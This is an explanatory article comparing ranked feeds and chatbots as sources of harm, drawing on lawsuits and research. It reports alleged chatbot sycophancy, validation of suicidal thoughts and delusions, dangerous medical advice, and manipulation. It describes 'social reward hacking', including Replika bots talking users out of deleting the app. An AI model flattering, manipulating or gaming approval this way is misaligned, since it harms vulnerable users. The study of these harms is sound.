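# Conversational AI and ranked feeds as sources of user harm

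## How ranked feeds and chatbots work, and the question between them

A ranked feed is a stream of posts or videos that software selects and orders for each user, usually by how likely that user is to react to them. A chatbot is a program that answers a person in ordinary language, turn by turn. Current chatbots write their answers with a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of it. Critics have long blamed feeds for harms from lost sleep to political polarisation, and they now make similar claims about chatbots. Researchers disagree on whether the two products harm users in the same way.

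A man who has quarrelled with his brother opens TikTok that evening. TikTok explains in its own guide how the software chooses what he sees. It already has a record of the videos he has recently watched, finished, liked or skipped, along with the accounts he follows, his region and his language setting. It retrieves a large number of videos that have passed moderation and estimates how likely he is to like, share, comment on, finish or skip each one. It combines those estimates into one score per video and sorts the videos by score. If two neighbouring videos are too similar, for example because they use the same sound, it replaces one of them. It then records how he responds to each video he sees. Other users' behaviour also affects his feed. If someone else watched two of the same videos and then a third, he is more likely to see the third.

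This process requires no information about the brother. If the man lingers on clips about family estrangement, the software may show him more of them, but it can only show him what somebody has already posted.

At ten he opens a chatbot and types three sentences about the quarrel. The software now has his own written account of it and generates a reply for him alone. The chatbot can ask exactly what the brother said and use the answer in its next reply. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) compares the two products step by step and finds the same cycle in both. The service observes behaviour, infers something about the user, adapts what it presents and receives a new response. However, a feed works from clicks and viewing time, while a chatbot works from requests, corrections and personal disclosures, some of them prompted by its own questions.

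Unlike a private chat, a feed gives users an audience of other people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes a platform as a complex system whose effects come from users, designers and creators adapting to one another. For instance, American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention.

Ranked feeds and chatbots can use similar technology. X (2026) has published the code of its "For You" feed, which ranks posts with a transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. X adapted this transformer from its language model Grok-1. The ranker outputs the probabilities that a user will like, reply to, dwell on, block or report a given post, whereas a chatbot outputs sentences. Some products now combine the two. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system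 at Meta that lets people say or type what they want to see, such as more cooking and fewer political clips. A language model keeps a profile of these wishes and reorders the posts, though predicted engagement still counts towards the final order.

### Engagement and companionship

Engagement means measured use of a product, such as time spent, clicks, messages sent or return visits. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, feeds depend on engagement as a proxy for what a company may care about, such as revenue or keeping its users happy. Those goals don't help software decide which post to show a particular person next, whereas a click or a pause gives immediate feedback on every post. The choice of proxy has consequences. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by click rate, misleading thumbnails flourished, and the company switched to expected watch time.

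The measure also lumps together very different acts. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) separates impulsive signals, such as resharing a link without opening it, from deliberate ones, such as answering a survey, and argues that feeds that rely on deliberate signals should come closer to what people want for themselves. The measure is, if anything, more ambiguous for chatbots. Forty messages about a quarrel may mean that the man is making progress, or that the first thirty didn't help him.

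A companion app is a chatbot product that its maker offers as a friend, partner or character rather than mainly as a tool for tasks. The legal category is wider. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. It exempts bots that serve only for customer service or technical help, game characters that keep to the game, and some voice-controlled speakers. The definition depends on what the system can do, so a general assistant could qualify under its wording even if its maker sells it for drafting emails. California's law does not refer to a chatbot's ability to retain user history or start conversations unprompted, but New York's earlier law does, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave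 of Chatbot Legislation* points out.

### What a chatbot retains and what training changes

The context window is all the text that a language model can refer to while it writes a reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to working memory. Every message and reply adds to it, so at the twentieth turn it normally still contains the man's first description of the quarrel and the chatbot's own earlier answers. If the second reply took his side, that verdict is part of the text the model continues when it writes the twenty-first. When the window fills up, some chat apps drop the oldest text, while others have the model summarise the conversation and carry on from the summary.

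The model carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless the product has a memory feature. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* describes one version, in which the model writes notes during a conversation and the app inserts them at the start of the next. A note that the user and his brother do not get on could affect the model's advice a month later, after the two have made up.

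Neither the window nor the notes change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to any text. Li and colleagues stress the difference between adapting to the current conversation, retrieving stored information about a user, and changing the model itself. In within-conversation adaptation, the replies change in response to what the user has just said, while the weights stay the same.

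Preference training changes the weights before the man types anything. In a common form, people read two replies to the same message and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot until its replies score well with that model. This procedure doesn't require measuring how long users stay. But people like to hear that they are right, and Li and colleagues cite research in which such training favoured answers that matched users' beliefs over truthful ones. This is usually called sycophancy, which means affirming a user's views or actions when the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it. For example, a chatbot given only one side of a family quarrel might declare the brother to be in the wrong.

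Preference training is one kind of population-level optimisation, which means adjusting a system to raise a measure averaged over many users. Another is the live experiment, in which a company gives two versions of a product to two groups and keeps the version with the better average. Feeds and chatbots both undergo population-level optimisation, and both also adapt to the individual. TikTok, for example, personalises its ranking for each user. Chatbots differ from feeds in that they adapt to the user's own words and can write something new in response.

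### Three senses of pursuing engagement

According to the law firm ZwillGen's summary, plaintiffs in several lawsuits allege that chatbots "prioritized engagement over safety". This allegation can mean three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

It may mean that the company wants engagement. An advertising business plainly has this motive, since longer use brings in more advertising revenue and more data for targeting advertisements, as Moehring and colleagues note. A subscription business has a more mixed motive, because it needs people to renew but each extra message raises its computing costs. The evidence would be internal targets and the measures managers use to judge their teams.

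It may mean that training rewarded engagement. To show this, one would need to know whether developers scored replies by the length of the conversation that followed, or chose between versions of the model by how many users came back the next day. The reward could also be accidental. If raters prefer warm replies, and warm replies keep people talking, training will lengthen conversations even if nobody intended it to.

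The claim may instead mean that the replies themselves tend to keep the user talking. For example, the man types that he is going to bed, and the reply raises a new question about his brother. One such reply proves little, because a considerate friend might do the same. Evidence for the claim would have to show a pattern over many conversations in which the replies make it harder to leave, especially after the user has said that he wants to stop. A tendency learned in training would be enough for the claim to be true, even if the chatbot had no such intention.

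*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), an experiment on feeds, shows that the effect of a company's software can differ from the company's aim. It re-ranked people's feeds on three platforms by criteria meant to be better for society and logged how long each person was active. Taken together, the new rankings reduced active time on Facebook and Reddit, as one would expect if the companies had already tuned their feeds to maximize it. On X, active time rose, so the platform's own ranking was evidently not maximizing those users' time, whatever X's managers want.

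It is easy to mistake evidence of what chatbots say for evidence of why they say it. UC Davis' *Considering the Dangers as Artificial Intelligence Gets Smarter, More Rapidly Adopted* reports that Martin Hilbert, a professor of communication, and five students audited 59 chatbots and found a steep rise in the rate at which they express intimacy. Hilbert says this happens because intimacy gets more data out of the user. That explanation concerns a motive or a training reward, and counting intimate phrases cannot establish either. The same rise would have occurred if the raters used in training had simply liked warm replies.

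### Four tests of a type of harm

Medicine has a useful example of the difference between type and degree. Beer and whisky do the same damage at different speeds. Methanol also makes people drunk, but the body turns it into formic acid, which can blind them, and one treatment is ordinary alcohol. The early symptoms are similar, but methanol causes injury through a different mechanism and requires different treatment.

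The most basic test for feeds and chatbots is mechanism, the steps by which using the product leads to the injury. A useful way to apply it is to imagine removing a part, for example by asking whether a user would still come to harm if the chatbot's replies no longer responded to what he disclosed. Moehring and colleagues distinguish harm from a particular item, such as a video that encourages self-harm, from harm through use itself, where no single item is objectionable but the person sleeps badly or cannot stop. Lost sleep looks much the same whether a feed or a chatbot kept the person awake. Because a single product can do more than one type of harm, feeds and chatbots have to be compared separately for each type.

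Harms also differ in how they are spread across users. Suppose that each of one product's million users loses a few minutes' sleep, while a hundred of another product's million users have a psychiatric crisis and the rest are fine. The sleep loss is a population-wide shift, meaning a small average change across very many users. The crises are tail harm, meaning severe harm to a small share of users, which an average can hide. Feeds do not fit neatly into the first category, however. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest.

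Attribution means showing that a particular product contributed to a particular person's harm. A chat leaves a transcript of what both sides wrote, which may help with attribution but doesn't establish what caused what. Li and colleagues observe that if a user grows more isolated over months of conversation, the chatbot may have contributed to the isolation, the isolation may have driven the user to the chatbot, or both.

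The remaining test is whether the same remedies work for both. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to exempt a group of users from design changes for a year or more and compare the outcomes, and a chatbot company could already do the same. They also want platforms to publish the weight that a feed's score gives to each predicted action, but a chatbot's reply has no direct equivalent of these weights. A California statute requires chatbot operators, at least every three hours, to remind users they know to be minors that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The reminder to take a break would also suit a feed.

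A difference of degree on one of these tests does not establish a separate type of harm. Li and colleagues hypothesize that the design of conversational systems tightens the feedback loop, because the system can write new text, interpret explicit statements, remember across sessions and connect one area of a person's life with another. They do not claim to have measured this. Even if it is true, feeds already differ in how tight their loops are, from the old kind that showed every post from followed accounts to TikTok's almost wholly algorithmic one, and a tighter loop alone hardly makes each step along that range a new type of harm. Differences on the other tests can also mislead. Chat logs may make a harm easier to trace without making it a different injury, and a process common to both products may do severe damage only to people who were already unwell. The case for a separate type becomes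 strong when a difference in mechanism also explains other differences, especially why a remedy that works on one product fails on the other. A difference of degree could be enough if the loop became too tight for the old remedy to work in time, but someone has to show that this has happened.

In the UC Davis article, Hilbert distinguishes chatbots from both television advertising and social media because chatbots hold one-to-one exchanges that feel like talking to a person, but his colleague Drew Cingel thinks much of what is known about social media also applies to AI.

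- Adaptive conversation is a new type of harm, because a system that composes each reply around one person's disclosures can act on that person by a route that no feed has.
- Chatbots continue what feeds began: companies optimise both for engagement, and conversation is a stronger form of the same pressure.
- Engagement is the wrong place to look, because the serious harm comes from chatbots that agree too readily with people who are already vulnerable, and it would occur even if nobody had tried to keep them talking.

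## The lawsuits and crises linked to chatbots

Most of what the public knows about severe harm linked to chatbots comes from lawsuits. A lawsuit opens with a complaint, which gives the plaintiffs' untested version of events. The company may admit parts of it and deny others. Only a judge or jury can make findings, and cases often settle before either does. The best-known suits concern the deaths of two American teenagers, a mother and son in Connecticut, and a boy in Lebanon. No court has decided whether a chatbot caused any of these deaths.

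### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is a companion app where people create and talk to chatbots, often modelled on celebrities or fictional characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after using the app for about ten months. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), the complaint alleged that he felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot named after a *Game of Thrones* character, and that the company neither offered him help nor told his mother when he expressed suicidal thoughts. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises the suit in stronger terms, as alleging that the chatbots fostered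 an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship with a child and reinforced his thoughts of suicide.

Character Technologies has said it takes safety seriously. It argued in court that its chatbots' output was protected speech, but a federal judge did not accept that argument at that early stage, according to *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026). Google says it played no part in developing the product. Both companies settled with Garcia in January 2026, so her account of the conversations remains an allegation.

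Character Technologies settled five such cases in early 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026). It had already barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. It expected to find a buyer by early December, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026), and said it would shut down the platform if it received no acceptable bid. Forty attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy court, partly because a buyer could lift the limits on minors.

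### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine, a California couple, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had used ChatGPT for several months. Courthouse News reports that, according to his parents, it began as his homework assistant and became his "suicide coach". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that, in between, the conversations grew friendlier, Adam started to open up about his life, and ChatGPT took on what the complaint calls the role of "confidant and therapist".

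The Raines allege that ChatGPT validated their son's most self-destructive thoughts and helped him plan his death, and that it was "functioning exactly as designed" when it did so. They also allege that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, since it already used software to block requests for copyrighted material.

OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026), the company said that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had tried to get around its safeguards. Both accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can repeatedly refer someone to a helpline and still write other replies that make matters worse.

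OpenAI has admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations, though it did not concede that this happened to Adam. If safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, anything that prolongs it adds to the risk, even if nobody designed the product to prolong conversations.

### The Soelberg murder-suicide

According to police, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former tech worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in early August 2025 at the home they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in a California state court that December, as Fortune (2025) reported. A few weeks later, Soelberg's estate sued OpenAI in federal court.

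Legal Newsline reports that the conversations at issue took place in the weeks before the deaths. Soelberg had divorced in 2018 and had struggled with alcohol. The federal complaint alleges that he turned to ChatGPT for advice and that it fed his belief in a conspiracy. It allegedly told him that he had uncovered a plot to stage an alien invasion and that his love had given the program a soul. Later, it allegedly told him that his friends were trying to kill him and that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him too. The state complaint also faults ChatGPT for failing to guide him towards professional help.

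The federal complaint describes Soelberg as "more than ready to believe" in this delusional world, but his estate argues that the deaths would not have occurred without ChatGPT. Both claims could be true, since a chatbot can push someone already prone to delusions into acting on them. However, Soelberg's conversations with ChatGPT are not enough on their own to establish whether the deaths would have happened without it.

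OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause that suit because the state case covered the same events. He refused on 13 April 2026. He reasoned that the state case concerns whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death, while the federal case concerns whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide, so resolving one might not settle the other. The ruling allows both cases to proceed and makes no finding about what ChatGPT did. According to Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* (2026), OpenAI and other chatbot makers argue that chatbot output is free speech outside product liability law, and they deny that chatbots are directly responsible for users' crimes.

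### Habib v. OpenAI

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 14 October. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives the family's account. Mathias had used ChatGPT only occasionally over nearly three years, to ask about homework, cameras, hiking routes and classic cars. He had no history of mental health problems. In January 2026 he decided to read Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* and asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult.

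The family alleges that over the next three months ChatGPT steered him from the Stoics to Nietzsche, nihilism and existentialism, and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death even though it had been told his age. At about 2:10 a.m. on 30 March, he asked it directly about ending his life. His parents allege that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities in the 23 days before he died. They also say that a police investigation identified prolonged exposure to personalised philosophical discussions as a contributing factor. This is the parents' account of the investigators' opinion, and no court has examined it. LBCI's article includes no reply from OpenAI.

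Whether ChatGPT steered Mathias depends on who raised each subject. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) that "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The count shows that the theme was persistent, but the terms belong to ancient ethics, and a boy reading a Stoic philosopher might have introduced them himself. The order of the messages would be better evidence of who raised them than the total.

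The case also differs from the others in its timing. The early suits against OpenAI concern GPT-4o, which critics accused of agreeing with users too much. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so Mathias's question on 30 March must have gone to a different model.

### The coordinated cases and the state suits

San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, grouped twelve suits, including the Raine case and the Adams estate's suit, as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431. Coordination lets one judge manage evidence and motions for all the cases without merging them into one claim. The order paused the suits until that judge took over. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and the bank acting for Adams's estate opposed it.

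Seven of the twelve suits were filed together on 6 November 2025. Four concern people who died by suicide, including 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, and the other three come from adults who say ChatGPT caused them psychological injury. According to Fortune (2025), the seven suits claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. In their motion for coordination, the plaintiffs say that these cases and the Raine case all involve GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025. The cases are therefore evidence about GPT-4o more than about chatbots in general.

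The proceeding is likely to grow. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists four private suits filed in San Francisco on 14 October, including the Habib case, and reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect these suits to join the proceeding. KQED was still covering the families' cases in the San Francisco court on 1 December, with no trial date or verdict reported in the coordinated cases.

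State governments have also sued. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, alleging that its products put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing and encouraged self-injury and isolation. In October it filed an unredacted version, which quotes chatbots insulting users and encouraging them to harm themselves. NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly"* (2026) notes that it is unclear how the quoted chats came about. The insults show that not every alleged harm comes from a chatbot that agrees too much. Pennsylvania sued the company in May after one of its chatbots allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist.

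Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued over similar concerns on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each of the eight sued in its own state court, but they share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints, so the filings do not reflect eight independent investigations.

The eight states' main charge is deception. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The alleged harms range from encouraging suicide and paranoia to giving poor tax advice and collecting children's data. Iowa adds a count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states also argue that OpenAI used sycophancy and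 imitation of human emotion to raise engagement and build dependency, but this is one part of a much wider case.

### What the complaints allege

The complaints contain at least four kinds of allegation, and several make more than one.

The plaintiffs in the coordinated cases say that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster dependency. Their motion lists a memory that stores intimate details, human-like warmth, heightened sycophancy, an insistence on continuing over many turns, and constant availability. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who sued alongside the Habibs, also allege that prolonged interactions caused them serious psychological harm. Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy group behind their suits, announced the three cases together.

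These allegations concern engagement, but heavy use alone doesn't establish that OpenAI rewarded it. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026) describes a suit by the parents of Bowen Wan, a Seattle software engineer who died in February 2026. They allege that her ChatGPT activity reached 10,761 messages in one month. That is about 360 a day, which suggests extreme reliance. Their main charge, however, is that ChatGPT gave her dangerous medical advice, which a much less frequent user could also have received.

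The Soelberg suits are the clearest example of claims that a chatbot affirmed a user's delusions. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* (2026) reports another suit, in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he had shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide. If a chatbot tells a frightened man that his mother really is spying on him, the reply may be dangerous even if he logs off straight away. Plaintiffs often connect this kind of claim to engagement by arguing that OpenAI built in flattery to keep people coming back, but that connection needs its own evidence.

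The label "delusion" is also too broad. The motion attributes "AI-related delusional disorder" to all eight people in its case summaries, including Adam Raine. But the published accounts of his parents' complaint describe despair that ChatGPT allegedly validated, rather than a loss of contact with reality.

**Isolating the user.** The coordinated plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT's constant availability can displace human relationships. The Soelberg complaint alleges that a chatbot turned a man against his friends and his mother. James Gates alleges that his estranged wife came to treat ChatGPT as her closest confidant, and that it invented new reasons for her to fear him, then helped her plan to kill him. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case for insufficient evidence. OpenAI told CBS News that it had banned her and given information to law enforcement (*Man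 sues OpenAI, alleges ChatGPT aided wife in murder plot against him*, 2026).

Isolation may lead to heavier chatbot use as well as result from it. Wan's parents say that frequent epileptic seizures had made her reluctant to leave her apartment.

**Supplying dangerous information.** Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT first recommended medical supervision but then drew up a plan for her to stop taking her epilepsy medicine. OpenAI called the circumstances heartbreaking and said that ChatGPT should not replace professional care. The parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose, allege that ChatGPT acted as a "drug coach", according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026). Families of people killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University have also sued OpenAI. One widow alleges that ChatGPT discussed with the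 accused gunman what would draw national attention. In November 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the amended Florida claims, according to Mathur-Ashton's *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026).

Engagement matters least to this kind of allegation, because a single exchange can supply the information, as might a search engine or an ordinary web page. Long use may still matter if it leads someone to trust the chatbot over a doctor, as Wan's parents argue.

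Other claims concern what a company failed to do. The Garcia, Raine and Habib families argue that a company should have acted on signs of danger. Paul Hebert, who runs a group for people recovering from dependence on AI, alleges that OpenAI ignored four notices about suicide that he sent in 2025, according to Tech Observer.

The same complaint underlies 41 suits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in February 2026 and then died by suicide. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that OpenAI closed the killer's first account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. The plaintiffs say that two employees had seen a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for notifying police.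 In asking for dismissal, it also pointed out that use of the account had fallen from about 30 messages a day to about three in the months before the attack. That drop is a weak answer to the claim that OpenAI ignored a warning, since someone planning violence may well stop discussing it, but it does make the case a poor example of harm through growing engagement.

### How the cases come to light

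A case reaches court after several kinds of selection. Someone must suffer an injury serious enough to justify a suit, someone must suspect the chatbot, and a lawyer must take the case. Frances and colleagues note that lawyers were already advertising for clients by April 2026. The firms behind most of the coordinated cases told the court they were investigating dozens of other potential claimants.

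Lawsuits rarely come from people who lost some sleep to a chatbot or from people whom a chatbot talked out of harming themselves. They therefore cannot be used to estimate how often harm occurs or whether chatbots do more harm than good. According to OpenAI's 2025 data, 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. With 900 million weekly users, that would be about 1.35 million people. Some people in a group that large would die by suicide whatever ChatGPT told them, so a death after such a conversation is not in itself evidence that the conversation caused it.

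Frances and colleagues expect companies to argue that excessive use was a symptom of a mental illness that arose independently. That may be true in some cases. The argument is harder to make about Mathias Habib if his family is right that he had no psychiatric history, though a teenager may hide symptoms from his family.

Lawyers also choose the chat excerpts that best support their client, often from thousands of messages, so readers of a complaint may not learn what came before a disturbing reply or how the chatbot handled the same subject on other days. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, calls the motion for coordination "a partisan presentation". The motion also gives two different ages for Joshua Enneking, one of the men who died, and dates the Raine complaint a year late.

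Companies also present chat records selectively. OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals in the Raine case leaves out the replies that the parents object to. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, OpenAI told the court that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. It also asked the judge to keep the account's full history sealed, saying disclosure might affect a Canadian police investigation. British Columbia's government and the local school district objected that this would hide more than 4,000 pages containing over 29,000 messages, and proposed redacting only the sensitive parts. The publisher of *The Wall Street Journal* has also asked for the records, and the judge scheduled a 17 December 2026 hearing on its request.

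## The view that adaptive conversation is a new type of harm

Some researchers argue that a chatbot can harm users in a way that a feed cannot, because it writes each reply in response to what the user has just said. Louis Rosenberg made this argument in *The Manipulation Problem* (2023), a few months after ChatGPT's release and before the lawsuits.

Rosenberg, of Unanimous AI, describes a loop in which an AI system tries to influence a person, senses the reaction, adjusts its tactics to be more persuasive, and starts again. People usually call this a conversation, he notes, and a good salesperson works the same way. If a customer hesitates over the price of a car, the salesperson might talk about fuel costs instead.

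Rosenberg explains the danger with control theory, the branch of engineering that uses feedback to steer a system towards a target. A homeowner sets a temperature, a thermometer measures the room, and a thermostat turns the heating up or down to close the gap. In Rosenberg's analogy, the user is the room, his reactions are the thermometer reading, and the chatbot is the thermostat. A third party sets the target, such as a sponsor who wants to sell the user something or a government that wants to change his mind. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future uses the same idea to distinguish tools, which amplify what a person does, from "prosthetics", which also send back output that influences him.

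Rosenberg compares influence campaigns on social media to buckshot fired at broad groups, and conversational agents to heat-seeking missiles. He expects such agents to draw on personal data, read faces and voices, and track whether appeals to facts, emotions or insecurities work best on each person. He is forecasting and offers no measurements of an agent that does all this. Li and colleagues cite a debate experiment in which a personalised GPT-4 was highly persuasive, though it did not isolate the effect of personalisation.

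Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, extends the argument to glasses that add computer-generated images and voices to the wearer's surroundings. He lists seven ways the wearer would be at a disadvantage, but not all of them are specific to conversation. For example, an AI agent may have a detailed profile of a user who knows nothing about it, but so may a feed. Two of the others apply more to conversation. The agent can simulate any emotion, so the user can't read its feelings as he might read a salesperson's. He may also defer to the agent because he believes it is cleverer than he is.

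### Social reward hacking

In Rosenberg's loop, somebody has to set the target. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that a target can also arise by accident during training. In AI safety, reward hacking is when a system scores well on its measure of success in a way its designers did not want. A standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to earn more reward for tidying up.

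Kirk and colleagues define social reward hacking as an AI system's use of social and relational cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions, so that it gains short-term reward at the expense of the user's long-term psychological well-being. The reward might be a longer conversation, more personal disclosure or a better rating. They count flattery as an example when it results from training a model to win users' approval. Another example is chatbots on the companion app Replika, which have tried to talk users out of deleting the app. They think this kind of influence may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, since people can at least recognise and guard against a scammer.

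On this view, conversation might matter in its own right because people respond socially to a technology that gives social cues and seems to be speaking to them itself, not just carrying messages from others. Britons spend almost five hours a day on their phones without forming a relationship with them, and most people on social media feel no deep attachment to the ranking software. People also take advice more readily from someone they feel close to. If that carries over to chatbots, a man would be more influenced by a remark about his colleagues from a chatbot he confides in than by the same remark in a stranger's video.

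A viewer can grow attached to a creator he watches every day, of course, but the creator doesn't answer him personally.

Kirk and colleagues use the term "socioaffective alignment" for fitting an AI system to its user's goals while allowing for how each influences the other. This influence makes it harder to tell whether the system is doing well. If months of agreeable replies have taught a user to expect agreement, he will rate them highly, and his ratings are no longer an independent check.

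Kirk and colleagues concede that feedback loops are not new and that recommendation systems have long influenced what people want. They say emotional attachment may amplify the effect, but a stronger effect is not by itself a new type of harm. The argument for a new type depends more on what a chatbot can do with a user's words.

### How a chatbot adapts with fixed weights

Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, warns that chatbots can "learn from each interaction, refining their manipulation in real time". A chatbot can adapt without the model itself changing while the user types, though this wording could suggest otherwise.

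Call the user's messages u and the chatbot's replies r. Just before the third reply, the history h consists of u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂ and u₃, along with any instructions from the company and any notes from earlier conversations. The model is a fixed rule, which researchers call a policy and write as π. For any history, the policy gives a probability to every possible reply, and the software draws one:

rₜ ~ π(· | hₜ; θ)

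hₜ₊₁ = (hₜ, rₜ, uₜ₊₁)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, which have no t because they stay the same at every turn while the history grows. Similarly, a chess program's code is the same at move forty as at move one, but it plays different moves because the position has changed. Training has already settled how likely the chatbot is to give each reply to a user who objects, hesitates or panics, and the conversation determines which of those situations it is in.

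The second line of the formula describes the feedback loop. The chatbot's next input includes its own last reply and the user's answer, which depends partly on that reply and partly on everything else in his life.

A feed can also adapt with fixed weights. If a man's viewing record changes, the same ranking model will give the same videos different scores. But the videos themselves are fixed once posted, whereas a chatbot works from the man's own words and can write something new. Voinea, Register and colleagues draw a similar contrast with novels in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026). A reader cannot change what happens to Dostoevsky's Prince Myshkin, but a chatbot's user helps to create the story that then affects him.

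### Five turns about colleagues

Suppose a man suspects that his colleagues are against him. He tells a chatbot that three of them stopped talking when he walked into the kitchen. The chatbot sympathises, says there could be several explanations, and asks whether anything else has happened. In his second message, he adds that nobody invited him to a planning meeting. The chatbot connects the two incidents and says it is easy to see why he has noticed a pattern.

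On the third turn he mentions that his wife thinks he is just overtired. The chatbot could reply that she means well but hasn't seen how these people behave. That reply undermines the one person arguing against his suspicion, and the chatbot could write it only because he had mentioned her. On the fourth turn he hesitates, because one of the three, Dana, covered a shift for him last week. The chatbot could suggest that people sometimes do favours to keep up appearances. On the fifth turn he asks what to do, and the chatbot helps him write a complaint to his manager that presents the two incidents as a campaign.

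The same process could have led him away from his theory. On the fourth turn, the chatbot could have replied that Dana's favour counts against the theory and that he might ask her about the meeting. That reply would also have depended on the whole history and addressed the same doubt.

TikTok could not have produced either reply. If he had lingered on videos about hostile offices, it might have shown him more of them, such as a list of signs that your colleagues are undermining you or a former manager's confession. These could deepen his suspicion, and in one respect they might be more convincing than a chatbot, since they come from people who seem to have been through it themselves, often with hundreds of commenters who agree. But no video would mention his wife or Dana. When he began to have doubts, the feed could at most register that he had skipped a video and show him another.

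### Four features that may tighten the loop

Li and colleagues hypothesise that four features of chatbots create a tighter feedback loop, in which observing a user, adapting to them and influencing them again are more closely connected.

Most obviously, a chatbot can generate new text. It can change its emphasis, supply a new justification or restate an argument in different words, as in the reply that explains away Dana's favour. It can also draw inferences from the meaning of what a user says. The man's remark about his wife shows exactly where the resistance to his theory lies, whereas a feed would have to infer this from what he skips. Li and colleagues point out that a chatbot can use the same information to give better advice or to repeat an interpretation he already accepts.

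Memory can extend the process over weeks, because a saved note that the man's colleagues are hostile would carry the mistake into later conversations. Finally, people use the same chatbot for many areas of life, so what it has inferred about his office could also affect its advice if he later asks for help with a job application or his marriage.

Memory and use across many areas distinguish chatbots from feeds less clearly than generation and inference from meaning do. The first two depend on how the company has set up the product, and a feed can also draw on a long record of its user. Generation and inference from meaning can work within a single chat. Even this distinction is imperfect, since Li and colleagues note that either technology can combine ranking and generation.

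Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, "not a demonstrated comparison of causal effect sizes", so a chatbot would not necessarily do the man more harm than a feed. If the chatbot gives good replies, a tighter loop may correct his mistake sooner.

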